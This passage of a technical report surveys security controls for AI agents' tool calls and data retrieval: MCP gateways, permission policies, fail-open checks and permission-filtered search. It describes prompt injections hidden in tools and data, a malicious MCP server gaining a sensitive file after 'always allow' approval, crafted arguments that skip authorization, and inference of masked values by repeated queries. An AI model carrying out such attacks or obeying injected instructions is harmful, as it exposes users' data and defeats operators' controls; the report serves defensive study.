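Forcing the models to choose a tool probably raised the failure rates, because they couldn't decline. In a separate test, Uppala let them decline and gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools couldn't fulfil. With only the allowlist, Haiku made no tool call for 99% of these, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Filtering raised Qwen's figure to 86% and Llama's to 29%. All three models are small, and Uppala accepts that the rates could differ for others.

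Filtering could also get in the way of legitimate work, so the same test included 140 ordinary requests that the agents had permission to carry out. This is how often the models completed them correctly:

| Model | No guidance | Explicit allowlist | Filtered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% | 77.9% | 82.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.3% | 60.7% | 48.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.4% | 19.3% | 18.6% |

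The gateway didn't block any permitted calls, so the drop for Qwen must come from how the model responded to a different list. Uppala doesn't explain Haiku's low scores, but Haiku tended to decline, which suggests that it may have called tools too rarely.

The gateway took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to process a request for the list of tools, and 99% of requests took less than 4.5. It spent most of that time looking up tools in a database. These figures come from one machine and exclude network delay, but they are small compared with the time a model typically takes to respond, which Uppala puts at between half a second and 30 seconds.

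### Long tool lists and their costs

Filtering also shortens the list of tools, which can matter when a company connects hundreds of them. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven MCP gateways of two types. Flat gateways put the description of every tool into the model's context. Hierarchical gateways give the model a few search tools, which it uses to look up the others when it needs them.

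The main experiments used 450 tasks in customer management, finance and travel. A third were ordinary tasks. Another third were direct attacks, in which the user's own prompt contained the malicious request. The rest were indirect attacks, with malicious instructions hidden in a tool or in the data that the agent read. Software checked the final state of each system to determine whether the task or the attack had succeeded. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the model, the results were:

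| Gateway | Type | Ordinary tasks completed | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore | Flat | 85.3% | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| Agentgateway | Flat | 86.7% | 43.3% | 46.0% |
| LiteLLM | Flat | 87.3% | 40.7% | 46.7% |
| Lunar MCPX | Flat | 89.3% | 42.7% | 47.3% |
| Enkrypt | Hierarchical | 86.7% | 46.7% | 38.0% |
| Strata | Hierarchical | 82.0% | 42.0% | 33.3% |
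| Bifrost | Hierarchical | 86.7% | 45.3% | 21.3% |

The type of gateway made no difference to direct attacks, as expected, since a tool list doesn't change the user's prompt. Indirect attacks succeeded less often through hierarchical gateways, and nearly all of the difference came from instructions hidden in tools. Bifrost did best because it truncates tool descriptions, which often removes the malicious text before the model reads it. Instructions hidden in data worked about equally well through both types, so a hierarchical gateway would do little to stop a malicious line in one of Mara's customer notes.

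Weaker models struggled to search for tools. With GPT-5.1 and the same agent software, agents completed an average of 47.5% of ordinary tasks through hierarchical gateways, compared with 75.3% through flat ones. Through Enkrypt, they completed 23.3%, and 11.3% of indirect attacks succeeded. Zheng and colleagues warn against treating that low attack success rate as evidence of security, because an agent that can't find its tools can't carry out an attacker's instructions either.

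They then added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools, drawn from a pool of 11,118 real ones. These are the averages for GPT-5.4:

| Measure | Flat, none added | Flat, 1,500 added | Hierarchical, none added | Hierarchical, 1,500 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 87.2% | 83.3% | 85.1% | 85.6% |
| Tokens per turn | 8,300 | 233,300 | 9,100 | 12,600 |
| Time per task | 20.8 s | 64.1 s | 30.1 s | 38.7 s |

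A token here is a short piece of text, the unit that models read and providers charge for. Flat gateways were faster with few tools, because the model didn't have to search first, but became slower somewhere between 500 and 1,000 added tools. The gateways differed greatly in cost but only by a few points in task completion, and each of those completion differences comes from a single run of 150 tasks per gateway.

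Adding a search tool to a flat list of tools didn't help. AgentCore offers one, but agents used it in at most 19 of 1,800 runs with any model, presumably because every tool was already in the context.

Zheng and colleagues ran the gateways with their default settings, so the attack figures don't measure how well a company's own rules would block harmful calls.

### Who writes the rules, and how they become too broad

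In AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a company's security, compliance and operations teams are expected to write the rules, without changing the agent's code. Someone who runs an agent at home has no such teams. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the user is often the only person available to set limits, and may know nothing about security.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested what happens when ordinary users write the permission rules. In the 2026 study, 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group set rules in advance, marking each kind of consequence "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent acted. Participants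 in that group approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

Companies can also describe a rule in plain English and have a language model translate it. The translation often loses a condition. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) describe how "the assigned nurse" can turn into a rule that admits every nurse. Similarly, "analysts may search customers in their own region" could become "analysts may search customers". That rule would still run without errors, and Mara's agent could then request 10,000 rows.

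Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy had a model translate 372 access statements into Rego. With a single prompt, only 15.3% of the translations passed all their checks, which covered both style and behaviour. When a statement limited access to a record's owner, the model left that condition out 60% of the time. Splitting each statement into parts and testing the code raised the overall pass rate to 50.3%.

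*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with Cedar. On 200 cases with a known correct policy, a model working alone produced an equivalent policy in 66% of cases, compared with 89% for the paper's system. The system breaks the requirements into small statements for a reviewer to approve, then uses software to prove that the finished policy matches them. If it doesn't, the software gives the model an example of a request that the policy wrongly allows or denies.

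The system completed 197 policies. Of these, 19 passed the proof but were still wrong, because the approved statements were wrong. Sixteen of the 19 allowed too much. The reviewer can be a person or another model, but Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers.

Editing a rule can also make it broader. In an example from AWS, a shop allows bulk discounts except on limited editions. An administrator changes the exception to cover only limited-edition orders of more than 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount it wouldn't have got before, even though the extra condition makes the rule look stricter. AWS's analysis software compares the two versions and reports that the new one is more permissive. It can also find rules that allow everything or contradict each other. It can't detect that a rule for "analysts" should have been limited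 to "analysts in their own region", because that depends on what the company intended.

*Ajar* (2026) measures excess permission directly. It tests a defence with calls that a task needs and calls that it doesn't, then reports the share of each that the defence allows, giving more weight to harmful excess calls. Of the five defences it tested, two allowed almost the same amount of excess but differed by 37 percentage points in the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed. One of the strictest defences also blocked the most calls that its tasks needed.

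## Requests the gateway misreads or never sees

A correct policy can still fail to protect the customer table if a call reaches the decision point in an altered form or never reaches it. The software in front of the decision point has to intercept each call, describe it accurately and enforce the decision. Companies can run that software in several places, and the information it receives about a call depends on where it runs.

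### Four places to check a call

An interception point is a place where software can check an agent's action before it happens. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, compares four of them:

| Interception point | Where it sits | What reaches it | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent code | A wrapper around each tool, inside the agent's program | Every argument and the tool's definition | The network address that the call goes to |
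| MCP gateway | Between the agent and an MCP server | The tool's name and arguments | Anything the agent does without MCP |
| Network proxy | On the agent's route to the web | The destination and the main fields of the request | The tool's definition, and actions on the agent's own computer |
| Coding-agent hook | A small program that a coding agent runs before each tool call | The tool's name and input, as the coding agent reports them | What a command does once it is running |

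A company can add a wrapper only to agents whose code it controls, but a proxy also works for other agents. Mara's customer search would pass through an MCP gateway with its region argument intact. If the agent instead ran a script that posted her customers' records to a website, the gateway would receive nothing, but a proxy could check the website's address. Even a proxy would miss the ping attack that Christodorescu and colleagues describe, because looking up another computer's address isn't a web request.

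A rule can also be in force at an interception point that lacks the information to apply it. Suppose a company lets agents send data only to approved addresses. In the system Shaw studied, an MCP gateway has no destination for a call unless someone has configured one for that tool. Without a destination, the decision point logs the rule as "not applicable" and allows the call, so the data can go to an unapproved address. Shaw advises operators to check that every rule they rely on can take effect at each point they use.

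### Testing one policy at all four points

Shaw built that system, Oathpost, and tested whether one policy gives the same answers at all four points. The test set combined 186 cases that came with the system and 1,360 generated ones, which varied details such as the size of numbers and the spelling of addresses. The decision point could evaluate 1,540 of these 1,546 cases. Shaw compared the decision, the verdict for each rule and the log entry at each of the other three points with those from the agent-code wrapper, which served as the baseline.

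Each run produced 1,865 comparisons, and all of them matched. But many cases never got as far as a comparison, because the interception point could not carry all the information they contained:

| Interception point | Cases compared | Cases it could not carry | Of these, due to the test adapters | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent code | Baseline | 0 | 0 | 39.5 ms |
| MCP gateway | 345 | 1,195 (78%) | 878 | 91.8 ms |
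| Network proxy | 1,173 | 367 (24%) | 0 | 54.7 ms |
| Coding-agent hook | 347 | 1,188 (77%) | 857 | 43.9 ms |

An adapter here is test code that feeds a case to an interception point. The adapter for the MCP gateway, for example, set no destinations for tools, so it could not feed the gateway most cases about destinations, although the gateway itself supports them. Without the cases that only the adapters ruled out, the shares fall to about 21% for both the gateway and the hook. Shaw identified those cases by reading the code, not by running them. The shares also depend on the mix of cases, more than half of which concerned destinations.

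The remaining gaps are limits of Oathpost's three interception points. None of them passes on when a caller's credential expires, and a web request has no field for the chain of agents acting for a user. The proxy therefore could not enforce a rule that lets only Mara's own agent act for her, and not a second agent that it has called.

All four points get their decisions from the same decision point, so their perfect agreement mainly shows that each one describes calls accurately. The evidence is also limited because Shaw wrote the system, the tests and the analysis, and used invented requests instead of real traffic.

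In five generated cases, the hook never queried the decision point. Its own check on the input's size failed first, on some unusual but valid numbers, and the hook treated that failure as oversized input. Depending on its settings, it then either refused the call or let it continue to the coding agent's ordinary permission checks, and it recorded no decision either way. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, a hook that returns no decision doesn't approve a call, so those checks might still stop it. Shaw tested the hook without a real coding agent and therefore doesn't know how often they would.

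The fix is to make such preliminary checks accept everything the decision point accepts. Shaw recommends looking first at size limits and input parsers, since each contains its own assumptions about what a valid request looks like.

Shaw also introduced faults to see whether the tests would catch them. In 217 cases, an interception point dropped the call's arguments before requesting a decision. The decision stayed the same in 97 of these, and Shaw detected the fault only by comparing the request the decision point received with the one the agent had made. In Mara's case, a gateway that dropped the argument "status: overdue" would cause no visible trouble today, because the policy checks only the region, but if the company later added a rule about status, it would not work.

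An error in the decision point would affect all four interception points. Oathpost therefore evaluates each request with two separately written policy engines and returns no decision if they disagree. Shaw made 350 small changes to the engines' code, one at a time. Of the 343 altered versions that loaded, 228 (66%) made the engines disagree in at least one case, and 86 (25%) passed every test, some because the change did not affect the engine's behavior. Five changes to code that the engines share made both give the same wrong answer, and the tests caught these only because a person had written down the right answers beforehand.

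The delays in the table were measured on one laptop and include writing each decision to a database. The hook's figure excludes the time a coding agent needs to start the hook. At 91.8 milliseconds per call, an agent that made 50 calls through the MCP gateway would wait about 4.6 seconds in total for decisions, which is little for a task where the model itself may take several seconds per step.

### When the decision service is down

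If the decision point doesn't respond, a fail-closed gateway blocks the call and a fail-open gateway forwards it. Suppose the decision point is down for 10 minutes while the company's agents make 1,000 calls, 10 of which the rules would have denied. A fail-closed gateway blocks all 1,000, including the 990 legitimate ones, and Mara doesn't get her list. A fail-open gateway forwards all 1,000, including the 10 it should have blocked, one of which might request every customer in the table. A delegation token would still limit Mara's agent to her own rows, but a shared account would not.

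A slow authorization service can have the same effect as one that is down. *External Authorization*, a documentation page for the widely used open-source proxy Envoy, gives a default time limit of 200 milliseconds for a decision and suggests a longer one for services that need time to warm up. The operator chooses whether Envoy forwards requests when the check fails, and Envoy counts the requests it forwards without a successful check. Someone has to monitor that count, because users don't complain when a gateway keeps forwarding requests after its checks stop working.

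Failing open is riskier if an attacker can cause the failure. The numbers that made Oathpost's hook skip the decision point were in a tool call's arguments, which the agent chooses, so a prompt injection could supply such a number. GitHub's security advisory *GHSA gq3v vvhj 96j6* describes a fault that let callers make the authorisation check fail and so bypass it wherever the operator had chosen to fail open.

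Products differ in whether they let a request through by default when a check fails, and some have changed that default. Agentgateway, an open-source gateway hosted by the Agentic AI Foundation, used to skip its external authorisation check if the service that performed it was missing or misconfigured, so every request passed. According to agentgateway's *Release notes*, version 1.0.0 rejects those requests until someone corrects the configuration. Oathpost fails open by default, letting requests through and raising an alert, even for agents whose policy it is supposed to enforce. According to an older version of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, a hook can block a tool call with one exit code, and the call continues after any other error code.

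Shaw advises operators to fail closed wherever they intend to enforce a policy. Oathpost stores this setting separately for each role, so a company could fail closed for agents that read customer records and fail open for agents that only search its public help pages.

### Keeping arguments in their fields

Even when the decision point works, the gateway may forward something different from what it checked. Guan (2026), who leads security at Wyze Labs, reviewed agentgateway for such mismatches in August and published the review, *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, with the Agentic AI Foundation.

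One mismatch can arise when a gateway translates between protocols. Many company services don't use MCP, so a gateway may have to turn a tool call into an ordinary web request by putting the model's arguments in the request's address or headers. Mara's search might become a request to an address ending in "region=north&status=overdue".

Some characters have a special meaning in a web address. For example, "&" separates one field from the next. If the gateway copies an argument into the address unchanged, text that belongs in one field can alter another part of the request, for the same reason that SQL injection works. The customer service then receives a different request from the one approved under the policy.

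A researcher known as spacewander had earlier found this fault in the gateways Higress, agentgateway, LiteLLM and Unla. Their developers used different programming languages and web libraries, which suggests that the mistake is easy to make. OSV's *CVE-2026-29791* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the fault in agentgateway as medium severity.

Agentgateway's developers fixed this in version 0.12.0. The gateway now encodes special characters in addresses so that the receiving service reads them as plain text. It accepts only the headers listed in the service's published description, and arguments can't overwrite headers that are already set or protected. The gateway has to do this itself because software further along the route can't determine where each argument should have ended.

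### Checking the whole request

A policy may need to inspect a request's contents, for instance to block any email that contains an account number. Storing a very large request while checking it takes memory and delays delivery, so gateways limit how much they hold. Before version 1.4.0, agentgateway gave the policy only the first part of an oversized request, without indicating that anything was missing, and then forwarded the entire request. Guan found that prohibited content could therefore get through if it came after the part the policy checked.

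Since version 1.4.0, a rule can use the field containing the full request only if the gateway has stored the whole request. Rules that need only the beginning, such as one that identifies a file's type from its first few characters, can use a separate field. Version 1.4.0 also fixed a fault in how the gateway reused sessions.

The repair works only if the company writes its rules in the right form, because a rule that refers to the full request can't be evaluated when the request is too large. If it is a "Deny" rule, agentgateway doesn't block the request. Its documentation recommends "Allow" or "Require" rules wherever a failed evaluation should block the request. In the email example, "deny emails that contain an account number" would let an oversized email through, but "require that the email contains no account number" would stop it.

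Other products handle large requests differently. Cloudflare, which filters web traffic for other companies, also gives its rules a shortened version of the request, but sets a "truncated" marker that a rule can check. Envoy Gateway's *Request Buffering* describes a setting that refuses any request above the limit. Refusal is the safest of these options, but it blocks legitimate large requests, such as an email with a large attachment, unless the company raises the limit and provides the memory to hold them.

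Guan points out that MCP's July 2026 release left the risks of translation and partial inspection unchanged.

### Servers outside central control

A gateway can't check calls to a server that an agent reaches directly. Public registries list thousands of MCP servers, and an employee can connect an agent to one without telling the security team. The security company OX Security analysed 15,465 of these listings and described the results in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). Many listings shared a host, so the analysis covered 5,095 distinct hostnames, which are the network names of the computers that run the servers:

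| Finding | Share of hostnames | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted outside the United States | 15.6% | 795 |
| Name no longer leads to a computer | 2.3% | 117 |
| Connected through a consumer tunnelling service | 0.45% | 23 |

A tunnelling service makes a program on a personal computer reachable from the internet, so companies that connect to a server through one may be sending data to somebody's home. Six hostnames belonged to expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. Whoever registered one would receive requests from any agent still set up to use the old server.

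A company with rules about where its data may go can't express them in MCP. Muncaster (2026) reports in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* that the protocol has no concept of a geographic region. An operator can also move a server to another country after a company has approved it. Which locations are a concern depends on the company, and a European one might worry more about the 84% of servers hosted in the United States than about those hosted elsewhere.

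OX Security counted listings, so its survey doesn't measure how many companies send data to these servers. Accounts of the survey's scope also differ, with OX Security's own article mentioning five registries and Muncaster naming three.

OX Security found that the marketplaces didn't vet the servers they listed. Reviewing the published code would help only partly, because a remote server may run different code. Servers that were once safe can also become unsafe. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that coding agents install abandoned servers that appear in their training data, and that nobody is fixing the serious flaws in those servers.

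User approval gives limited protection. In another OX Security test, which Muncaster describes, a Claude Code user gave a malicious server permanent permission when it asked for a harmless file, and the server then obtained a sensitive file without a further prompt. Anthropic replied that the "always allow" option is documented to work this way. The option saves the result of one check and applies it to later requests, a practice Saltzer and Schroeder warned about in 1975. An approval limited to the first file would have led to a second prompt.

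InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* argues that companies need controls beyond the gateway for this reason. Microsoft restricts its own staff to trusted servers and maintains a catalogue of them. A company can enforce such a catalogue with a network proxy that blocks every destination not on the list, including servers that an employee or agent has added without asking. However, the list identifies servers by name, so the company has to keep checking who runs them. If a listed domain expires and somebody else registers it, the proxy will still allow requests to it.

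## Filtering the records that a permitted call returns

A gateway can confirm that Mara's agent may call a search tool, but the call may not show which records the tool will return. Suppose the company keeps a note on each of its 10,000 customers, and Mara asks what her customers have said about late deliveries. The agent calls a tool that searches the notes by meaning, with "late deliveries" as the only argument. The call contains no region to compare with her token, and the best matches may come from anywhere in the company, so software closer to the data has to check each note.

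### A condition for secure retrieval

To make documents searchable by meaning, a program splits them into short passages called chunks and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers. Chunks with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. The search converts the query in the same way and finds the nearest chunks, which the application adds to the model's context. The distance between two vectors does not depend on who may read the texts.

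Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, a paper from the software company Red Hat, define the set of documents that a secure search may return:

{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and policy(u, d) = permit }

D is the whole collection, d is a document in it, q is the query, u is the user and θ is the lowest relevance score that counts as a match. Suppose θ is 0.7. A southern customer's complaint about a late delivery might score 0.9, but the search must leave it out because Mara isn't allowed to read it. A note about a discount for one of her own customers might score 0.2, so the search leaves it out as irrelevant. Many search engines return a fixed number of best matches instead of using a threshold, but the permission check is the same.

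As at the gateway, this check must take the user's identity from a trusted source, not from the model. In an example from AWS's *Implement effective data authorization mechanisms to secure your data*, a medical receptionist types "I am a doctor" and asks for a patient's medical details. The application sends the receptionist's real role to the records tool separately, and the tool's code removes the fields that receptionists may not read.

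### Rows, columns and documents

Row-level security is a database feature that adds a condition to every query on a table. In the database PostgreSQL, these two commands would limit each analyst to their own customers:

```
ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_customers ON customers
  USING (analyst = current_user);
```

If Mara's agent then requests every row, it gets only her 400 rows. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the database applies the policy before the conditions in the user's query, except that a few functions guaranteed not to leak data may run first. If row-level security is on and nobody has written a policy, the query returns no rows.

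However, `current_user` is the account connected to the database, so the policy can't apply Mara's limits if the agent connects with a shared account. Administrators' accounts bypass the policy, and so does the table's owner by default. A company could therefore write a correct policy and still expose all 10,000 rows if its agent connects as the table's owner.

Column masking hides values instead of rows. It might return an email address as "jXXX@XXXX.com", while the table keeps the full address. Microsoft's *Masking Sensitive Data in Azure SQL* (2026) recommends masking for databases that AI agents reach through MCP. But as MadhumitaTripathyMSFT explains in *Dynamic Data Masking* (2026), on Microsoft's Azure SQL blog, the database still compares the real values when a query filters on a masked column. An agent that can choose its own filters but sees only masked credit limits can therefore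 check whether a customer's limit is above $50,000, then above $25,000 or $75,000, depending on the result. By halving the range each time, it can find any limit between $0 and $100,000 to the nearest dollar in 17 queries. Denying access to the column is safer, because the database can then reject such queries, as PostgreSQL does.

Document searches usually run on an index, which is a separate copy of the content, so the permissions have to be copied too. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* describes a service that compares each document's stored permissions with the user's identity and groups. The service can copy permissions automatically from some sources, including SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, but the company has to supply them for others. Documents can also carry sensitivity labels such as "confidential". Microsoft says that if the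 service can't evaluate those labels, the service returns an error instead of a partial or unfiltered list.

### Filtering during the search or afterwards

A search can apply permissions while it looks for matches, or other software can remove forbidden results afterwards. The company can also build a separate index for each group of users. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the three approaches:

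| Approach | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Filter during the search | Most vector databases support it | A policy change can mean relabelling every chunk |
| Separate indexes | A search can't cross into another group's data | Shared documents need several copies |
| Filter afterwards | Easiest to build | The database has already released forbidden chunks, and only the filter keeps them from the model |

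Filtering after the search can also leave too few results. Suppose the application needs five of Mara's notes and fetches the 25 best matches to allow for some removals. Her 400 notes are 4% of the total. If relevance doesn't depend on who owns a note, about one of the 25 matches will be hers. The application then gets one note instead of five, even though she may have many about late deliveries.

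One is only the average. A formula from Das, Devadkar and Godbole (2026), in *Recall-Bounded Staleness for Filtered Multi-Tenant ANN Graph Indexes under Concurrent Updates*, gives the recall, which here means the share of the five best permitted notes that the user receives. If X of the fetched notes are permitted and the application wants k, recall is min(X, k)/k. Treating each fetched note as having an independent 4% chance of being Mara's gives these results:

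| Notes fetched | Average number that are Mara's | Average recall for five places |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 20% |
| 125 | 5 | 83% |
| 180 | 7.2 | 95% |

With 25 notes, there is a 36% chance that none is hers. Even 125 notes won't reliably fill the places, because some searches find fewer than five of hers.

Relevance often depends on ownership. More than 4% of the best matches will be Mara's if northern customers have more trouble with deliveries, and fewer will be if the problem is mostly in the south. In tests by Das and colleagues, their formula was off by 0.2 percentage points on average when the permitted records were spread evenly through the data, but using the average share overestimated recall by up to 26 points when the permitted records were clustered. A company should therefore base the number of records it fetches on its harder queries, not the average one.

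Fetching more candidates takes longer. By the reasoning in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026), a search over the whole index would have to examine about 25 times as many candidates for Mara as a search over her notes alone (10,000 / 400). A separate index for each role avoids this, but a document that ten roles may read then needs ten copies. Han and colleagues propose a compromise that groups documents by who may read them and copies some groups, up to a storage limit. For a user who may read most of the collection, they find that searching everything and filtering afterwards takes less work.

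A filter inside the database may still run after the search. According to pgEdge's documentation for pgvector, which adds vector search to PostgreSQL, a query that uses an approximate index scans the index first and filters second. By default it considers 40 candidates, so a filter that matches 10% of rows leaves about four. For Mara's 4%, it would leave fewer than two. Since version 0.8.0, pgvector can keep scanning for more results, but this option is off by default.

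### The OGX study

Arceo and Narsing tested permission filtering in OGX, an open-source framework for running agents, formerly called Llama Stack. They created three fictional tenants, for finance, engineering and legal, with 100 documents each. They sent 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user's query for engineering documents, and 90 prompt injections that tried to get around the restrictions.

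They ran every test with and without the filter, which they call a gate. They also varied where the agent's loop ran, because a loop on the user's side could skip the gate. These are the shares of probes that returned another tenant's data:

| Setup | Cross-tenant probes | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98–100% | 62–80% |
| Gate | 0% | 0% |

The high failure rate without a gate is unsurprising, since the probes asked for other tenants' documents and nothing stopped the search from returning them. Most of the injections also succeeded without tricking the system, because the search simply returned relevant documents. With the gate, the prompt's wording made no difference because the gate checks the user's permissions, not the prompt.

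The gate added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Checking the user's identity took about 14 of those milliseconds, finding the tenant's document store took about 5, and evaluating the policy took less than 1. When the test used a commercial API, the model took 3 to 7 seconds to reply.

The gate blocked every leak whether the loop ran on the client (the user's side) or on the server. But on the client, security depends on the client calling the gated search. A compromised client could call an ungated one instead, and almost every probe would leak again. When the loop runs on the server, the client controls the query but not how the search runs. The median response with the gate took 6.4 seconds on the server, compared with 3.4 seconds on the client.

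In another test, Arceo and Narsing used sqlite-vec, a small vector database that can't filter during a search. The software fetched five times as many chunks as it needed and removed the forbidden ones. No data leaked, but recall collapsed as the collection grew:

| Chunks in the collection | Recall for five places |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

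At 50,000 chunks, users received one in 500 of the results they should have. Recall fell in proportion to the growth of the collection, as it would if one tenant's number of documents stayed fixed while other tenants added more. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that filter during the search, such as pgvector. According to pgvector's documentation, however, whether it filters during the search depends on the index and settings.

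The guarantee of zero leaks holds only if the sign-in system matches each user to the right tenant, every document carries the correct owner from the start, and the database applies the filter correctly. The experiment did not test the first condition, because it used a mock sign-in system that simply mapped tokens to tenants. The data was also synthetic, and each document belonged to one tenant. Real companies have documents that several overlapping groups may read, and these are harder to label correctly.

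### Can a language model write the labels?

A company with millions of old documents may not know who should be able to read each one. Each time a request arrives, it could have a language model decide. *ARBITER* (2025) tested such a filter on synthetic data. The filter enforced access correctly 85% of the time, which its developers considered too low for deployment. A model could instead label each document once, in advance, and ordinary software could enforce the labels.

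In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) tested labelling in advance by building a gate for a fictional medical clinic. Each document has a sensitivity tier, such as "clinical" or "financial", and an access list of the roles that may read it. The gate checks that the user's role is on the list. If the document is about a particular person, the user must also be assigned to that person, so a doctor can't read every patient's records. The gate doesn't read the request's text, and it denies anything it can't positively approve.

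The clinic had 105 documents and 24 users, which gives 2,520 possible requests. With labels written by people, the gate permitted 259 and denied 2,261, exactly as the policy required. Thornton and colleagues then had language models write the labels from each document's title, type, subject and text, with guidance on what each role should see. They repeated the labelling five times with identical instructions. The first four columns of figures below come from the first run, and the last counts the requests whose outcome changed between runs:

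| Model | Correct tier | Correct access list | Wrongly permitted | Wrongly denied | Changed between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Opus 4.8, no extended thinking | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
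| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

The models were fairly good at identifying what a document contained but much less reliable at deciding who should receive it. Every wrongly permitted request came from an error in an access list. GPT-5.4 wrongly permitted the fewest requests, but it blocked 100 of the 259 legitimate ones.

Thornton and colleagues argue that a better model wouldn't solve this, because the answer isn't in the document. A record can show that a patient has diabetes, but not whether the clinic lets its billing staff read about it. Their results give this view some support, since GPT-5.4 did worse on access lists than its two smaller versions. A majority vote over five runs didn't help much either. For Sonnet 5, the vote wrongly permitted 66 requests, more than any single run did.

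The models were graded against one person's labels, so some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable. Those labels can't explain why the models' answers changed between runs, although the Anthropic models ran at default settings that may add some randomness.

In a separate test without the gate, the models judged 214 disclosures from court cases involving HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The most accurate model agreed with the courts 87.8% of the time, but it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

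Thornton and colleagues suggest that models draft descriptions of documents and an accountable person approves the access lists, though they haven't tested this arrangement. The data company Databricks sells software that divides the work in a similar way. Ispas, Wilder and colleagues explain in *ABAC row filtering and column masking policies, governed tags, and data classification* that the software uses language models and other methods to tag columns that contain, for example, health data. Administrators write the rules for each tag, and people can correct the tags. This gives the model the task it did better in Thornton and colleagues' test. But the rules apply only to columns with the right tag, so they don't mask a sensitive column that the software misses.

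### Wrong and outdated labels

A small share of wrong labels can expose many records when most of the collection is off limits. If 1% of the 9,600 notes that belong to other analysts carried Mara's name by mistake, even a filter that worked perfectly would let her agent read 96 of them. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting document searches, reports that some defences remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of labels are randomly corrupted.

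A label can also become outdated after the indexing software copies it. Microsoft (2026) warns that someone whose access to a SharePoint document has been revoked may still be able to find its content through the search index until the next update. If the index updates daily at 2 a.m. and Mara changes department at 9 a.m., her agent could keep finding her old department's documents for 17 hours. More frequent updates shorten the gap, and Microsoft has added a preview feature that picks up some permission changes without reindexing everything. Results already saved in a session store need their own check, because updating the index doesn't change them.

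Checking permissions in the live database avoids most of this delay, but not all of it. PostgreSQL's documentation describes a case in which an administrator lowers a user's clearance and adds secret text to a row in the same transaction. If the user requests the row at that moment, the database can check the old clearance and return the new text. The administrator can prevent this by locking the clearance table during the change, though this slows the database somewhat.

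### What an empty result reveals

A filter can leak information by reporting how many records it removed. The Hacker News (2025) reported that ServiceNow, a platform that many large companies use to manage internal work, displayed the number of rows that its security rules had hidden from a list. Researchers at the security company Varonis found that they could infer the hidden data by combining this count with search filters. For example, a user could filter for salaries above a certain amount, check the count and try again with a different amount. Varonis reported the flaw in February 2024, and ServiceNow issued a security update in May 2025.

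A search engine can reveal information about hidden documents even if it never returns them. Elastic's *Security limitations* explains that Elasticsearch calculates relevance scores from the whole index, including documents the user may not read. A user can also write a search that counts the hidden documents containing a given word. In Mara's company, an analyst could learn that 12 notes in another region mention "insolvency". A separate index for each region would prevent this, because the counts would cover only that region's notes.

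Removing results silently creates a different problem, which is that the agent's answers can be wrong. If Mara asks how many customers across the company have complained about late deliveries, her agent may find three and report that there are only three, because nothing in the results shows that the filter removed another 70. PostgreSQL has a setting that returns an error if a policy would remove any rows. It is meant for tasks such as backups, where missing data could be disastrous. For ordinary users, though, the error reveals that hidden rows exist.

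Thornton and colleagues' gate can withhold a document silently or give the model a reason for withholding it. A safer option for Mara's search is to attach the same notice to every result, such as "This list includes only records you may read", whether or not the filter removed anything. The agent can then warn her that the count may be incomplete without revealing whether any records are missing.

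## The session store: ownership, expiry and deletion

Mara's 400 rows stay in the session store for 30 minutes. During that time, her agent can use them in several tool calls by passing their identifier, called a state handle. The database's row filters protect the table but not this copy, so the customer server has to delete the copy on time and prevent anyone else from getting it.

### What a session store holds

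| Content | In Mara's session | What another user could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Her request and the agent's replies | Learn what she is working on, and read any data the replies quote |
| Tool results | The 400 customer rows | Read the records directly |
| Files | A spreadsheet of overdue customers | Copy the records in one step |
| Workflow state | A note that the email to Jon is written but not sent | Resume or change her task |
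| Credentials | The token for the customer service | Fetch new records until the token expires |

Credentials are the most dangerous of these to lose, because they give access to data outside the store. A company can avoid that risk by keeping credentials in a separate vault.

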